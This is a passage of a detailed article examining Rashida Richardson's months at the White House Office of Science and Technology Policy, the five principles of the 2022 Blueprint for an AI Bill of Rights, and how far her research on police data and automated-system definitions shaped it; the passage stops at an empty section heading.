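# Rashida Richardson at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

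## Who Richardson is and what the Blueprint says

Rashida Richardson is an American lawyer who works on the civil rights effects of data-driven technology, especially when governments use it. From July 2021 to February 2022 she was a senior policy advisor, with data and democracy as her portfolio, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and technology. During those months OSTP began work on a "bill of rights" for people affected by decisions that software helps make. OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022 as a non-binding white paper with five principles. Richardson had left about eight months earlier, so her name on the staff list does not show how much of the document came from her.

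### Richardson's career

Richardson earned her law degree from Northeastern University in 2011. Her curriculum vitae lists a few months at Facebook that autumn, reviewing governments' requests for user data, and then two and a half years as a staff attorney at the Center for HIV Law and Policy in New York. In January 2015 she became legislative counsel at the New York Civil Liberties Union, the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union. She led its work on privacy, technology, surveillance and education, according to *Rashida Richardson*, a profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The job included lobbying, drafting bills and advising officials.

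In April 2018 she moved to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and was then at New York University. As director of policy research, she led research teams and helped officials and advocates with technical questions. Her best-known work, a 2019 article on biased police data, dates from this period. In August 2020 she became a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School and a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a policy organization in Washington. She left AI Now that October and held the other two positions until July 2021.

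Richardson joined the Northeastern faculty as assistant professor of law and political science on 1 July 2021 and took the White House post the same summer. In Northeastern University's announcement, *Northeastern law scholar with a focus on data justice appointed to White House post*, she said that a civil rights practitioner like her "traditionally might not have been in this office". She took her hiring as a sign that the administration meant to look at technology with equity in mind. MeriTalk, a trade outlet that covers government technology, reported that she was in OSTP's Technology Division.

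In February 2022 Richardson went to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, as attorney advisor to its chair, Lina Khan. She advised Khan on enforcement, regulation and policy, and still held that job when OSTP published the Blueprint. In April 2023 she joined the payments company Mastercard as senior counsel for artificial intelligence.

*Rashida Richardson*, an undated profile by her university's Institute for Experiential AI, still lists her in the Mastercard post. The institute also lists her as its senior AI policy expert. Her current teaching rank is less clear, because the profile's heading lists her as a part-time lecturer at the law school, while its text lists her as an assistant professor of political science and an adjunct professor of law.

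### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's previous arrangements for science advice. Until then, each president had set up advisory bodies at will and the next had often disbanded them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). The 1976 act made science advice a permanent function of the Executive Office of the President, under a director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

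The U.S. Code lists the director's legal functions in half a page, under *Director; Associate Directors*. The main one is to advise on the scientific and technological aspects of issues that need attention at the highest level of government. The director also evaluates the federal effort in science and technology, helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review agencies' research budgets, and helps the president coordinate federal research. The president may assign other tasks. The list includes no power to issue regulations for companies or other agencies.

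OSTP has access and a convening role instead of that power. Its staff chair or co-chair most of the committees of the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which departments coordinate science policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office also acts as a sounding board for agency executives and helps to resolve disputes over which agency leads on what. It is a small office, and Congress gave it $7.96 million for the 2023 fiscal year. It can gather views, write a document and urge others to adopt it, but it cannot make them comply. Reporters noticed this limit as soon as the Blueprint appeared, for instance in TechTarget's *AI Bill of Rights blueprint lacks enforceability*.

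OMB, by contrast, can issue instructions that bind federal agencies. Under both the Biden and Trump administrations, it issued memoranda setting minimum risk management practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Biden memorandum directly to the Blueprint. Sorelle Friedler was OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy while the Blueprint was being prepared, which gives her firsthand knowledge of that history but also a possible bias. If their account is right, text from an advisory office can gain legal force once an office with the necessary power adopts it.

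### The five principles

The principles fill only three pages, and in them OSTP addresses the reader as "you". Each principle sets out a protection people should have and lists what designers, developers and users of automated systems should do to provide it.

The first is Safe and Effective Systems. Developers should consult the communities that a system will affect, test it before release in conditions close to real use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. After testing, they may decide not to deploy it. One of OSTP's examples is a commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model predicted less well than its designer had claimed, and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue". The harm here is that the product did not work as promised, not that it treated some groups of patients unfairly,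 and the remedy under this principle is outside evaluation.

The second principle, Algorithmic Discrimination Protections, concerns unfairness. Under OSTP's definition, algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. Because the definition covers impacts as well as treatment, a developer can discriminate unintentionally. One example in the Blueprint is a loan pricing model that used educational history as an input. It was much more likely to charge applicants a higher price for refinancing a student loan if they had attended a historically Black college or university, even after controlling for other credit-related factors. The college is plausibly what OSTP calls a proxy, an attribute so closely correlated with a demographic trait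 that it can stand in for it. OSTP recommends that developers test their data for proxies and remove them where they can. It also recommends that they report the results of disparity testing in an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the assessment whenever possible.

Under the third principle, Data Privacy, a system should collect only the data strictly necessary for its specific context and should protect privacy by default. Consent justifies collection only where people can give it meaningfully, and OSTP rejects the usual block of terms and conditions as inadequate. Stricter expectations apply in "sensitive domains" such as health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. For example, the breathing machines that people with sleep apnea use at night gather data for medical purposes but also send usage records to the patient's insurer, which may then refuse to pay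 for the device. Patients did not know that anyone other than their doctor was monitoring them. The principle also covers surveillance, and OSTP wants its potential harms assessed before deployment and its scope limited.

The fourth principle, Notice and Explanation, concerns people who do not know that software played a part in a decision about them. In one example, a lawyer could not find out why an older client with disabilities had lost Medicaid-funded home care until a witness revealed in a court hearing that the state had adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. Under the principle, the client would have received plain-language notice that the system was in use, the name of the organization responsible for it, and an explanation with the decision or soon after. The explanation should match the stakes, and in high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, OSTP expects developers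 to use only models whose full behavior they can explain in advance.

An explanation may not change the outcome, so the Blueprint includes a fifth principle, Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback. People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human where appropriate, and to reach a person quickly when the system fails or they want to contest its result. A hospital's software once denied a patient pain medication because it had confused her medication history with her dog's. She found the cause herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without. OSTP therefore expects organizations to do more than provide a human reviewer. If the reviewer overrules the system, the organization must enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and take steps to prevent the error from happening again.

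The hospital case would also fit under the first principle, since the software was clearly unsafe. This overlap is deliberate. OSTP describes the principles as a set of backstops, so that a harm not prevented by one may be prevented by another.

### Which systems the principles cover

The Blueprint covers automated systems that have the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Rights include privacy, voting and freedom from discrimination. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and employment, and critical resources and services include healthcare and government benefits. A system can be covered without proof that it has already caused harm, and effects on communities count as well as effects on individuals.

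The first half of the test excludes little. An automated system is any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The definition leaves out only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, that does none of these things. Whether a system is covered therefore depends mostly on the second half. A ten-line formula that decides who receives a state benefit would be covered, but a video game opponent that runs on an advanced neural network normally would not, because although it is an automated system, nothing important depends on it.

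OSTP gives two reasons for basing the test on a technology's effects rather than on how advanced it is. First, definitions of AI and the capabilities of systems change quickly, so a test based on them would soon be out of date. Second, less sophisticated tools can do the same harm. The mix-up between the patient and her dog needed no machine learning, and neither did the Colorado unemployment system, which required applicants to own a smartphone to verify their identity and had no readily available human alternative. A test limited to AI could have excluded both cases.

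This choice leaves the scope somewhat vague. OSTP defines "automated system" but not "artificial intelligence", and it sets no threshold for "meaningfully". Instead, an appendix gives examples, from predictive policing, tenant screening and credit scoring to ankle monitors and electrical grid controls. OSTP also asks that protective measures be proportionate to the harm or the risk of it, which softens the effect of the wide scope.

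Members of Congress later objected that the Blueprint's definition did not match the one in the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Arati Prabhakar, by then OSTP's director, replied that the documents were not contradictory, according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. A company following both would still have had to work with two definitions.

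### The Technical Companion

Most of the Blueprint's length lies in its second part, "From Principles to Practice", which OSTP calls the Technical Companion. Its five chapters, one for each principle, fill nearly forty pages, and each has the same three parts:

- "Why this principle is important" describes the problem and gives real cases, including those above.
- "What should be expected of automated systems" lists practical steps for testing, oversight, independent evaluation and reporting.
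- "How these principles can move into practice" collects laws, policies and technical methods that already do some of this.

In the chapter on notice, for example, the Medicaid case is in the first part and the call for an explanation at or soon after the decision is in the second. The third part includes an Illinois law that requires private companies to give people written notice before collecting their biometric data, and federal laws that require lenders to tell applicants why they were denied credit. The chapter on data privacy has extra material on sensitive domains.

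The middle part best shows what OSTP wanted. The principles call for testing in a sentence, while the Companion explains who should test, what baseline they should use, and what the report should contain. OSTP presents these expectations as a starting point for more specific standards in particular sectors. It notes that many mirror existing practice in technology development and that others go further. The third part gives illustrative examples, which OSTP says it neither criticizes nor endorses.

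### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Richardson joins the Northeastern faculty and begins at OSTP. |
| October 2021 | OSTP announces that it will develop "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world". |
| November 2021 | On 10 November OSTP invites the public to take part. |
| February 2022 | Richardson leaves OSTP for the Federal Trade Commission. |
| October 2022 | On 4 October OSTP publishes the Blueprint. |

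## What the record shows of her part in the work

Richardson worked at OSTP for about four of the twelve months between the announcement of the bill of rights project and the publication of the Blueprint. Few documents relate to what she did in that time. The main ones are her CV, two reports of her appointment, and the appendix in which OSTP listed its public events. None of them describes her working on the Blueprint's text.

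### Her duties at OSTP

According to her CV, Richardson developed legal analysis, policy proposals and strategies for the executive branch on subjects including AI, privacy, surveillance, data governance and government purchases of technology. She "planned, co-led, and facilitated" consultations with federal agencies and with people outside government. She also collaborated on speeches, op-eds and other public messaging, and served as an expert on technology policy and civil rights for OSTP's director and other senior advisers to the president.

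All of this would fit work on the Blueprint, but she does not mention it. A legal analysis of surveillance, for example, could have contributed to the data privacy principle or to unrelated White House work.

The Blueprint's absence from her CV is also weak evidence that she did not help draft it. The CV has entries from 2023, so she had time to add the Blueprint, and her publications include a report with nine co-authors, so she does not leave out group work as a rule. But the Blueprint has no byline, and her list of selected talks leaves out two OSTP events that she opened in November 2021, so she may well have left out her share of an unsigned draft too.

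In the summer of 2021, Richardson told Northeastern University that she would work with federal agencies and executive offices on the administration's approach to data, emerging technologies and civil rights. She also said that someone like her "traditionally might not have been in this office," which is good evidence of how she saw her appointment. But OSTP had not yet announced a bill of rights, so her remark is not evidence of what she later did on it.

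MeriTalk placed Richardson in OSTP's Technology Division, without giving a source. If that is right, she worked in a different division from two of the three officials who later signed the announcement of the Blueprint. Those two held posts in Science and Society, while the third, Sorelle Friedler, had the same portfolio as Richardson, data and democracy. Richardson also opened public events for the project, so she was involved in it whichever division she worked in.

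### The public process

OSTP publicly launched the project on 8 October 2021, about three months after Richardson arrived. That day *Wired* published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, by Eric Lander, then OSTP's director and the president's science adviser, and Alondra Nelson, its deputy director for science and society. Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans, who had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. Many of their examples concerned training data. A hiring tool that learns the features of a company's current staff may reject good applicants who are unlike them, and a mortgage algorithm can infer race and poverty from a zip code.

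Lander and Nelson offered four possible rights:

- to know when AI plays a part in decisions that bear on your civil rights and liberties, and in what way;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community;
- to have meaningful recourse if an algorithm harms you.

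They also suggested that the federal government could enforce such rights by refusing to buy products that violated them or by requiring its contractors to comply, and that new laws could fill the gaps.

These four rights cover most of what became the five principles a year later, so a rough outline existed while Richardson was in the office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that the article "articulated the vision of what we wanted to do". Only Lander and Nelson signed it. Richardson may have helped with it, since op-eds were among her duties, but she does not name any that she worked on.

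On the same day, OSTP issued a request for information on biometrics. The request covered technologies that identify people, or infer things such as their emotions or intentions, from their faces, voices, movements or heart rates. It was open for written comments until 15 January 2022 and received 130 responses. These came from Clearview AI, Palantir and the International Association of Chiefs of Police, among others, and from civil rights groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, Color of Change and Richardson's former employer, the New York Civil Liberties Union. OSTP also held two online listening sessions on biometrics, on 18 and 29 November, attended by more than 300 people in total.

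Richardson was at OSTP for all of this. She had left by March 2022, the date of the synopsis that OSTP commissioned from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, so she could not have used the finished synopsis while she worked there.

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that in its biometrics request OSTP had looked at biometrics broadly, according to their effects on people, and that this upset some who wanted it to use their established definition. OSTP later took the same approach to automated systems in general, and this was one of the Blueprint's more distinctive choices. The approach was already in use during Richardson's months at OSTP, though nobody has recorded whose idea it was.

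In November OSTP co-hosted six online panels. The dates and co-hosts below come from its notice, *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public*, and the speakers' names come from the appendix to the Blueprint PDF.

| Date (2021) | Panel | Co-host | Welcome for OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Consumer rights and protections | German Marshall Fund | Rashida Richardson |
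| 16 November | The criminal justice system | Electronic Privacy Information Center | Suresh Venkatasubramanian |
| 17 November | Equal opportunities and civil justice | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies | Rashida Richardson |
| 18 November | AI and democratic values | Mozilla Foundation | Sorelle Friedler |
| 18 November | Social welfare and development | New America | Suresh Venkatasubramanian |
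| 23 November | The healthcare system | Center for American Progress | Alondra Nelson |

The PDF is the better source for checking Richardson's part. In the web version of the appendix, *Listening to the American People*, OSTP kept the summaries, moderators and panelists but left out the people who gave the welcoming remarks.

### The two panels that Richardson opened

The consumer panel covered AI products, internet-connected devices and "smart city" services. Its members included a vice president of TechNet (a technology industry association), a data journalist from The Markup, and a campaign director from the Partnership for Working Families. According to OSTP's summary, some panelists compared the spread of AI with urban planning, where past successes and failures had shown the need to balance ownership and use rights with a community's health, safety and welfare. Some described smart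 city projects in which strict transparency requirements had given more say to people without money or political power. Others wanted clear guidelines so that companies would know what was expected of them.

The panel on equal opportunities covered education, housing and employment. Its members raised remote exam proctoring, facial recognition at the entrances to housing complexes, automated background checks on tenants, and workplace surveillance. Some objected to the reuse of data outside its original setting, such as when a past eviction or a criminal justice record keeps someone from getting housing. Various panelists also argued that these tools shift the burden of oversight from employers to workers, schools to students, and landlords to tenants.

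The panelists proposed remedies close to those in the Blueprint. They asked for community input, public reporting, better notice and consent, explanations of decisions, third-party audits, and local validation, which means checking that a system works where people will use it. They also wanted people to be able to opt out and use a human process instead. These similarities do not establish that the Blueprint's principles came from this panel.

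However, OSTP published the summary with the finished Blueprint, and whoever prepared it may have picked out the points that matched. Its account of the equal opportunities panel leaves out at least two arguments that panelists made. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People*, Frida Polli, the chief executive of the recruitment platform pymetrics, said that algorithms could make hiring fairer than the standardized tests employers had used for decades. Fabian Rogers, a New York tenant organizer who urged policymakers to concentrate on fixing the systems that technology supports, also wanted oversight boards of community members with the power to decide which technologies a government uses.

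Richardson gave a welcome, a small role, at two of the six panels, as often as Venkatasubramanian did. This proves that she represented OSTP in public on this project, but not that she chose the topics or the speakers. There is a hint that she helped arrange the consumer panel. Until July 2021 she was a senior fellow in the German Marshall Fund's Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative, which co-hosted the event, and Karen Kornbluh, the initiative's director, gave the other welcome. Planning such events was among Richardson's duties, so it is plausible that she made the connection.

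The criminal justice panel shows the limits of that kind of inference. Richardson sat on the advisory board of its co-host, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and the panel discussed predictive policing, the subject of her best-known article. Venkatasubramanian, whose OSTP title was assistant director for science and justice, gave the welcome. Richardson may have helped behind the scenes, but OSTP's appendix does not mention her in connection with this panel, even though its subject was the one where her expertise was most obvious.

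Her remarks in her two welcomes are harder to establish, because OSTP summarized only what the panelists said. For the 17 November event, the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies' *Advancing Equal Protections & Civil Justice in an Automated Society* (2021) has a video but no transcript. The German Marshall Fund's *Consumer Rights and Protections in an Automated Society* describes the theme but has no video. OSTP wrote in the appendix that recordings of the panels were online, so her remarks seem to survive on video rather than in print.

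She may also have joined some of the private meetings that OSTP held with companies and advocacy groups. The appendix lists the organizations, from Google and Microsoft to the Legal Aid Society, but gives no dates or names of OSTP staff.

### Who gets credit for the text

OSTP put no byline on the Blueprint, so the evidence on authorship comes mostly from biographies, event programs and interviews. Nelson has the strongest claim. The Center for American Progress, where she became a senior fellow, said in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI* that she led the document's drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption. An employer may overstate her role, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Alondra Nelson*, similarly says she "led a team in writing" it. Neither organization names the rest of the team in these descriptions.

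After Richardson, Venkatasubramanian is the clearest case. The program for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Hill Briefing* lists him as "Co-Author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022) describes him more modestly, as a White House adviser who helped develop the guide. Hendrix introduced him as someone who "had a hand in writing it", and Venkatasubramanian spoke of "a whole team of us".

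The evidence that Friedler worked on the Blueprint comes mostly from her public role. She signed OSTP's announcement of 4 October 2022 with Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer, the chief of staff of the Science and Society Division. That December she presented the Blueprint for OSTP at a Brookings event. A year after publication, she and Venkatasubramanian spoke about putting it into practice on a panel listed in Data & Society's *AI Bill of Rights Program* (2023). She very likely worked on the text. Fields-Meyer's signature is weaker evidence, because someone can sign an announcement without having written the document.

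No participant appears to have publicly described Richardson's part. Venkatasubramanian did not mention her when he explained the process to Hendrix, but he named almost no one at OSTP besides Nelson, so the omission is weak evidence about her role.

The Blueprint's endnotes are more informative because they help to date the writing. OSTP recorded access dates for many of the web pages it cited, all of them between 17 April and 12 September 2022. The notes also cite events from those months, such as federal guidance in May on hiring software and disability, and a lawsuit the Federal Trade Commission filed in August against a seller of location data. Richardson had left in February, so OSTP must have written, or at least heavily revised, much of the Technical Companion after she had gone.

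There is no evidence that she helped with the Blueprint from her next job, at the Federal Trade Commission, though in theory she could have. She was the chair's liaison for work with other agencies, and Venkatasubramanian recalled that agencies talked to OSTP constantly while it was drafting the Blueprint. He also said that OSTP staff could speak to regulators only with lawyers present, which would have made informal help awkward.

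The dates do not settle whether Richardson helped draft the principles themselves. The principles take up three pages, draw on few sources, and follow an outline that Lander and Nelson had published in October 2021. Someone at OSTP could have written a first version that winter, when Richardson worked there. The documents establish that she took part in the consultation, but whether she drafted any of the text is unknown.

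## Her writing on data and civil rights compared with the Blueprint's text

Three of Richardson's articles, on police data, racial segregation, and how laws should define automated systems, address many of the same subjects as the Blueprint. The article on police data came out in 2019. The other two appeared in law journals in 2022, but drafts of both date from 2021, so OSTP staff could have read all three while working on the Blueprint.

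### Police data

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, mostly from past police records. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, asked what happens when the police broke the law while making those records. They call such records "dirty data", a term that covers planted evidence, manipulated statistics and racially biased arrests.

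"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" identifies thirteen jurisdictions where a predictive policing system was in use or in development during the same period as official findings of corrupt, biased or illegal policing. The findings had to come from sources such as government-commissioned investigations or court-monitored settlements. In nine of the jurisdictions, dirty data was available to train or inform the software. The evidence was inconclusive in the other four.

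The availability of police data to a predictive system does not prove that the system used it. "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" acknowledges that secrecy about the systems often made it impossible to establish a direct link between them and the data. The thirteen jurisdictions were also chosen for known police misconduct, so they do not represent American policing as a whole. The study is good evidence of a risk in such departments, but it cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

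Chicago was their strongest case. The Illinois Institute of Technology developed the Strategic Subject List for the city's police, who had used some version of it since 2012. It ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender. The Justice Department later examined police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional use of force. At least four of the list's eight variables were based on arrests, which do not always lead to convictions. The list held 398,684 people, and 56 percent of the city's Black men under thirty had a score. A RAND Corporation study of an early version found that it had not reduced gun violence.

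The article reports that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70 percent of that group had high scores. Those scores could not have come from their own arrests, so biased arrest data was probably only part of what was wrong with the list.

Some vendors had tried to solve the problem by leaving out the most suspect records. PredPol, for instance, excluded drug offenses and traffic citations. Richardson and colleagues think such measures are likely inadequate, for three reasons:

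- Police departments have little incentive to identify their own bad records for a vendor.
- Nobody has a method for spotting biased practices as they happen, so recent data may contain biases that no one has documented.
- No adjustment can restore what the police never recorded, such as much white-collar crime.

They therefore want restrictions or bans on data from periods of unlawful policing. None of the legal agreements they reviewed included one.

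The Blueprint comes closest to her writing in its data rules under Safe and Effective Systems. OSTP expects developers to show that their data is relevant, either through research on its causal influence or through a reasonable expectation that it will be useful. They should not rely "solely" on the data's "historical connection to the outcome". A vendor could not defend using arrest records merely by pointing out that past arrests predict future ones. But "solely" still allows that connection as one reason among several, and OSTP does not rule out records from periods of unlawful policing.

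Under the Blueprint, developers should also track derived data, which algorithms produce from other data, because it may lead to feedback loops. Criminal justice data should get extra oversight. That data should be reused in another setting, such as a private business, only if the reuse is legally authorized, the benefits to the people affected outweigh the risks, and reasonable steps are taken to reduce those risks.

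Richardson and colleagues had described how dirty data spreads between agencies, as when police in Mesa, Arizona, used a regional data-sharing platform that included a sheriff's records from years of unlawful policing. OSTP's reuse rule would help most when such records are used outside the criminal justice system. A department that trains a policing tool on its own arrest records is arguably not reusing them in a new setting, so it would face the extra oversight but perhaps not the stricter test.

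### Segregation and harm to communities

Even accurate data can reproduce unfair conditions. In *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society*, Richardson (2021) argues that racial segregation plays a central part in the inequalities that data-driven technologies reproduce and amplify in the United States. Segregation affects how people develop these technologies, how they understand algorithmic bias, and which remedies they think appropriate. On this view, someone who sees bias as an error in the data will try to correct the data but leave the segregation that produced it unaddressed.

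*Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) describes how Boston's public schools adopted a "home-based" assignment system in 2014 to reduce long-standing segregation and give children better options near home. A 2018 evaluation found that the system had intensified segregation. This could have happened even if every address in the system was correct, because where Black and white families live apart, a rule that favors nearby schools will tend to keep their children apart too.

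OSTP asks developers to look beyond numerical errors by reviewing data for bias in light of its "historical and societal context" and assessing a system's effects on equity during design. But the remedies mostly concern the system itself: changing its inputs, choosing a fairer model, or reconsidering its use. This is partly because the Blueprint is meant to guide developers, who cannot fix social conditions such as a city's segregation through software.

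Richardson's writing and the Blueprint are closer on harm to communities. OSTP says the effects of automated systems may be easiest to see in communities, where existing legal frameworks have sometimes provided inadequate protection. It therefore wants organizations to redress harm to both individuals and communities, and it counts neighborhoods, families and Tribes as communities.

*Dirty Data* describes a harm that individual complaints would miss. Heavy policing of a neighborhood can reinforce stereotypes about the people who live there. Others then call the police about harmless behavior, and their calls become new data for the software. Still, concern for harm to whole groups is common in civil rights work, so this resemblance to the Blueprint does not point to Richardson in particular.

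### A policing tool under the Technical Companion

Suppose a city has two neighborhoods, North and South, with the same amount of crime. Officers have made many unlawful arrests in North, so the records show 300 arrests there and 100 in South. A court finds the policing unconstitutional. The department then proposes to train software on those records to allocate patrols.

Without intervention, software that assigns patrols based on the records will send three-quarters of them to North. If officers make arrests in proportion to their patrols, three-quarters of next year's arrests will also be in North. The forecast will look accurate, and the original error will persist indefinitely.

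The main expectations in OSTP's Technical Companion would apply as follows:

1. **Consultation.** The department should consult affected residents and civil rights experts early, document their concerns, and reconsider the plan in light of them. People in North would presumably bring up the court's ruling.
2. **Relevance.** The department cannot rely only on the fact that past arrests predict later ones. It needs some other reason to think that these arrests show where crime occurs, and the ruling makes that hard to find.
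3. **The thing predicted.** Developers should pay particular attention to whether the outcome they predict is valid. The department wants to forecast crime, but its records measure arrests. It could switch to calls for service, although Richardson and her co-authors think those are open to bias too.
4. **Derived data.** Arrests on patrols that the software directed would feed back into it. An arrest record is not strictly an algorithm's output, so a literal reader might exempt it. But OSTP's own policing example blames a feedback loop on the reuse of both past arrests and predictions, so the department should track these records.
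5. **Proxies.** If most residents of North are Black, location is a proxy for race. OSTP says to remove proxies or, at a minimum, to avoid giving them undue weight. Software that forecasts places cannot do without location, so in a segregated city the department could take only the weaker option.
6. **Testing.** The department should compare the software with its existing procedures and treat human performance as the minimum. Here the human baseline is unlawful policing, so the software could beat it and still be unacceptable. A test against new arrests would be no better, because the forecast of 75 percent would come true.
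7. **Disparities.** The department should measure effects by race and document a justification for any disparity it leaves in place. If it cannot adequately reduce a harmful disparity, it should reconsider using the software.
8. **Oversight after launch.** The department should keep monitoring the system, give outside evaluators access, and report what data may be missing or wrong.

A department that took these steps seriously would probably give up the arrest records by the third step, but one determined to have the software could write a justification at each step and continue. The court's ruling plainly belongs in any review of the data's historical context, but nothing in the steps makes it decisive. Under the restrictions Richardson and her co-authors proposed, the ruling could have barred the use of the records before anyone designed the tool.

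### The definition of an automated system

In her 2022 article, Richardson defines "automated decision system" in two ways, with a narrow definition nested inside a comprehensive one. The comprehensive definition is for laws meant to investigate these systems, for example by creating a task force or requiring a list of systems in use. It names 25 things a system may do, from predicting to calculating. The narrow definition is for laws that ban systems or impose duties such as audits. Both refer to government decisions, though she says they can also apply to private ones.

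She made the definitions broad because harmful systems can look ordinary, and someone looking for neural networks would overlook them. Idaho, for example, used a formula in an Excel spreadsheet to cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional.

Technical lists also go out of date. Richardson compares them with American cloning bills from around the end of the 1990s, which focused on the procedures available at the time, while Canada chose a broader definition that could cover later ones. Finally, she wrote the kinds of impact into the definition itself because developers and officials often overlook the harm a system does.

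OSTP also chose a broad definition based on effects, but another possible source for its wording is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. Two senators and a representative introduced the bill on 3 February 2022, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's notice *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). It would have required companies to assess the impact of their algorithms, but Congress did not pass it. GovInfo, the federal government's archive of official documents, has a later version with the same definition.

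| Element | Richardson's narrow definition | Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic object | "systems, software, or processes that use computation" | "any system, software, or process" that "uses computation" | "any system, software, or process that uses computation" |
| Role | Aids or replaces government decisions, judgments or "policy implementation" | Produces a result that is a basis for a decision or judgment | Determines outcomes, makes or aids decisions, informs "policy implementation", collects data, or otherwise interacts with people |
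| Techniques | None; names five functions, such as classifying | "machine learning, statistics, or other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques" | The same words as the Act |
| Exclusion | None in the definition | "passive computing infrastructure" | "passive computing infrastructure" |
| Effects | "opportunities, access, liberties, rights, and/or safety" | In a separate definition of a "critical decision" | "rights, opportunities, or access", in the second half of the scope test |

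The Act is the closer source for the techniques and the exclusion. It excludes technology that does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision. OSTP narrowed the exclusion by also requiring that the technology not inform policy implementation or collect data.

B Cavello, a former adviser to Senator Ron Wyden, one of the bill's sponsors, confirms the connection. In *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries by Winters, Cavello and Richardson on legal definitions, Cavello lists the Blueprint among the policies that referenced the Act's definition.

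Richardson is also unlikely to have contributed the list of techniques, because her article cites a California bill with almost the same wording as an example of an inadequate definition. She also deals with exemptions separately, by examining particular technologies such as spam filters and accounting software.

The Blueprint's phrase "policy implementation" and its direct reference to rights, opportunities and access are closer to Richardson's article than to the Act. Someone at OSTP may have started from the Act and added to it from her article. However, "policy implementation" is an ordinary phrase in government, and Richardson developed her definitions in workshops with nine other scholars and practitioners, any of whom could have passed on the wording.

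Richardson may also have influenced the Blueprint through the bill. Her draft of *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2021) is dated 24 March 2021, more than ten months before the bill's introduction. Cavello says Richardson's research helped inspire the bill's treatment of spreadsheets as consequential technology. If the draft already had her final wording, the phrase about systems, software and processes could have passed from her paper to the bill and then to the Blueprint without her writing anything at OSTP.

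### From likeness to influence

None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites a work by Richardson, even though one of its examples is about predictive policing. In that example, an algorithm repeatedly sent police to neighborhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was higher elsewhere. OSTP cites a 2016 article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To Predict and Serve?*, and a 2021 investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo for this example.

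Richardson and colleagues had also cited Lum and Isaac, so some of the similarity comes from a shared source. They also cited *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), which Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped write. Both later worked on the Blueprint at OSTP, so the office had other experts on feedback loops and did not need Richardson to point out the problem.

OSTP's example also does not mention illegal policing, which was the subject of the most distinctive part of her article. A feedback loop can arise from the mathematics of a system even when the police act lawfully. Richardson and her co-authors added an account of how illegal policing corrupts the records in the first place.

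Missing citations are weak evidence that she had no influence. OSTP put no endnote on its definition of an automated system, although part of the wording is identical to the Act's. It could also have used an article of hers, or advice she gave in a meeting, without citing it. Her influence is more likely in the definition than in the policing passages, even though she is known as an expert on police data.

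The Blueprint also differs from Richardson's work on how to handle bad data. She and her co-authors wanted independent audits, as OSTP does, but they doubted that technical corrections could fix police records. OSTP generally expects developers to test for problems and reduce them, and to reconsider the system if that fails. In *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing*, an article in her college's magazine, Richardson (2019) advised officials tempted by the software to start by asking residents how a limited budget could provide the social support their communities lacked. OSTP's consultation starts with a proposed system, which residents can object to and the organization may decide not to deploy.

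## Whether the Blueprint meets her standard of accountability

Before joining OSTP, Richardson had published detailed proposals for holding governments accountable for automated decisions. The Blueprint meets much of the standard they set on testing, explanation and human review. It falls well short on the power to force an organization to stop using a harmful system, and it allows more secrecy than she had accepted.

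### The standard she had published

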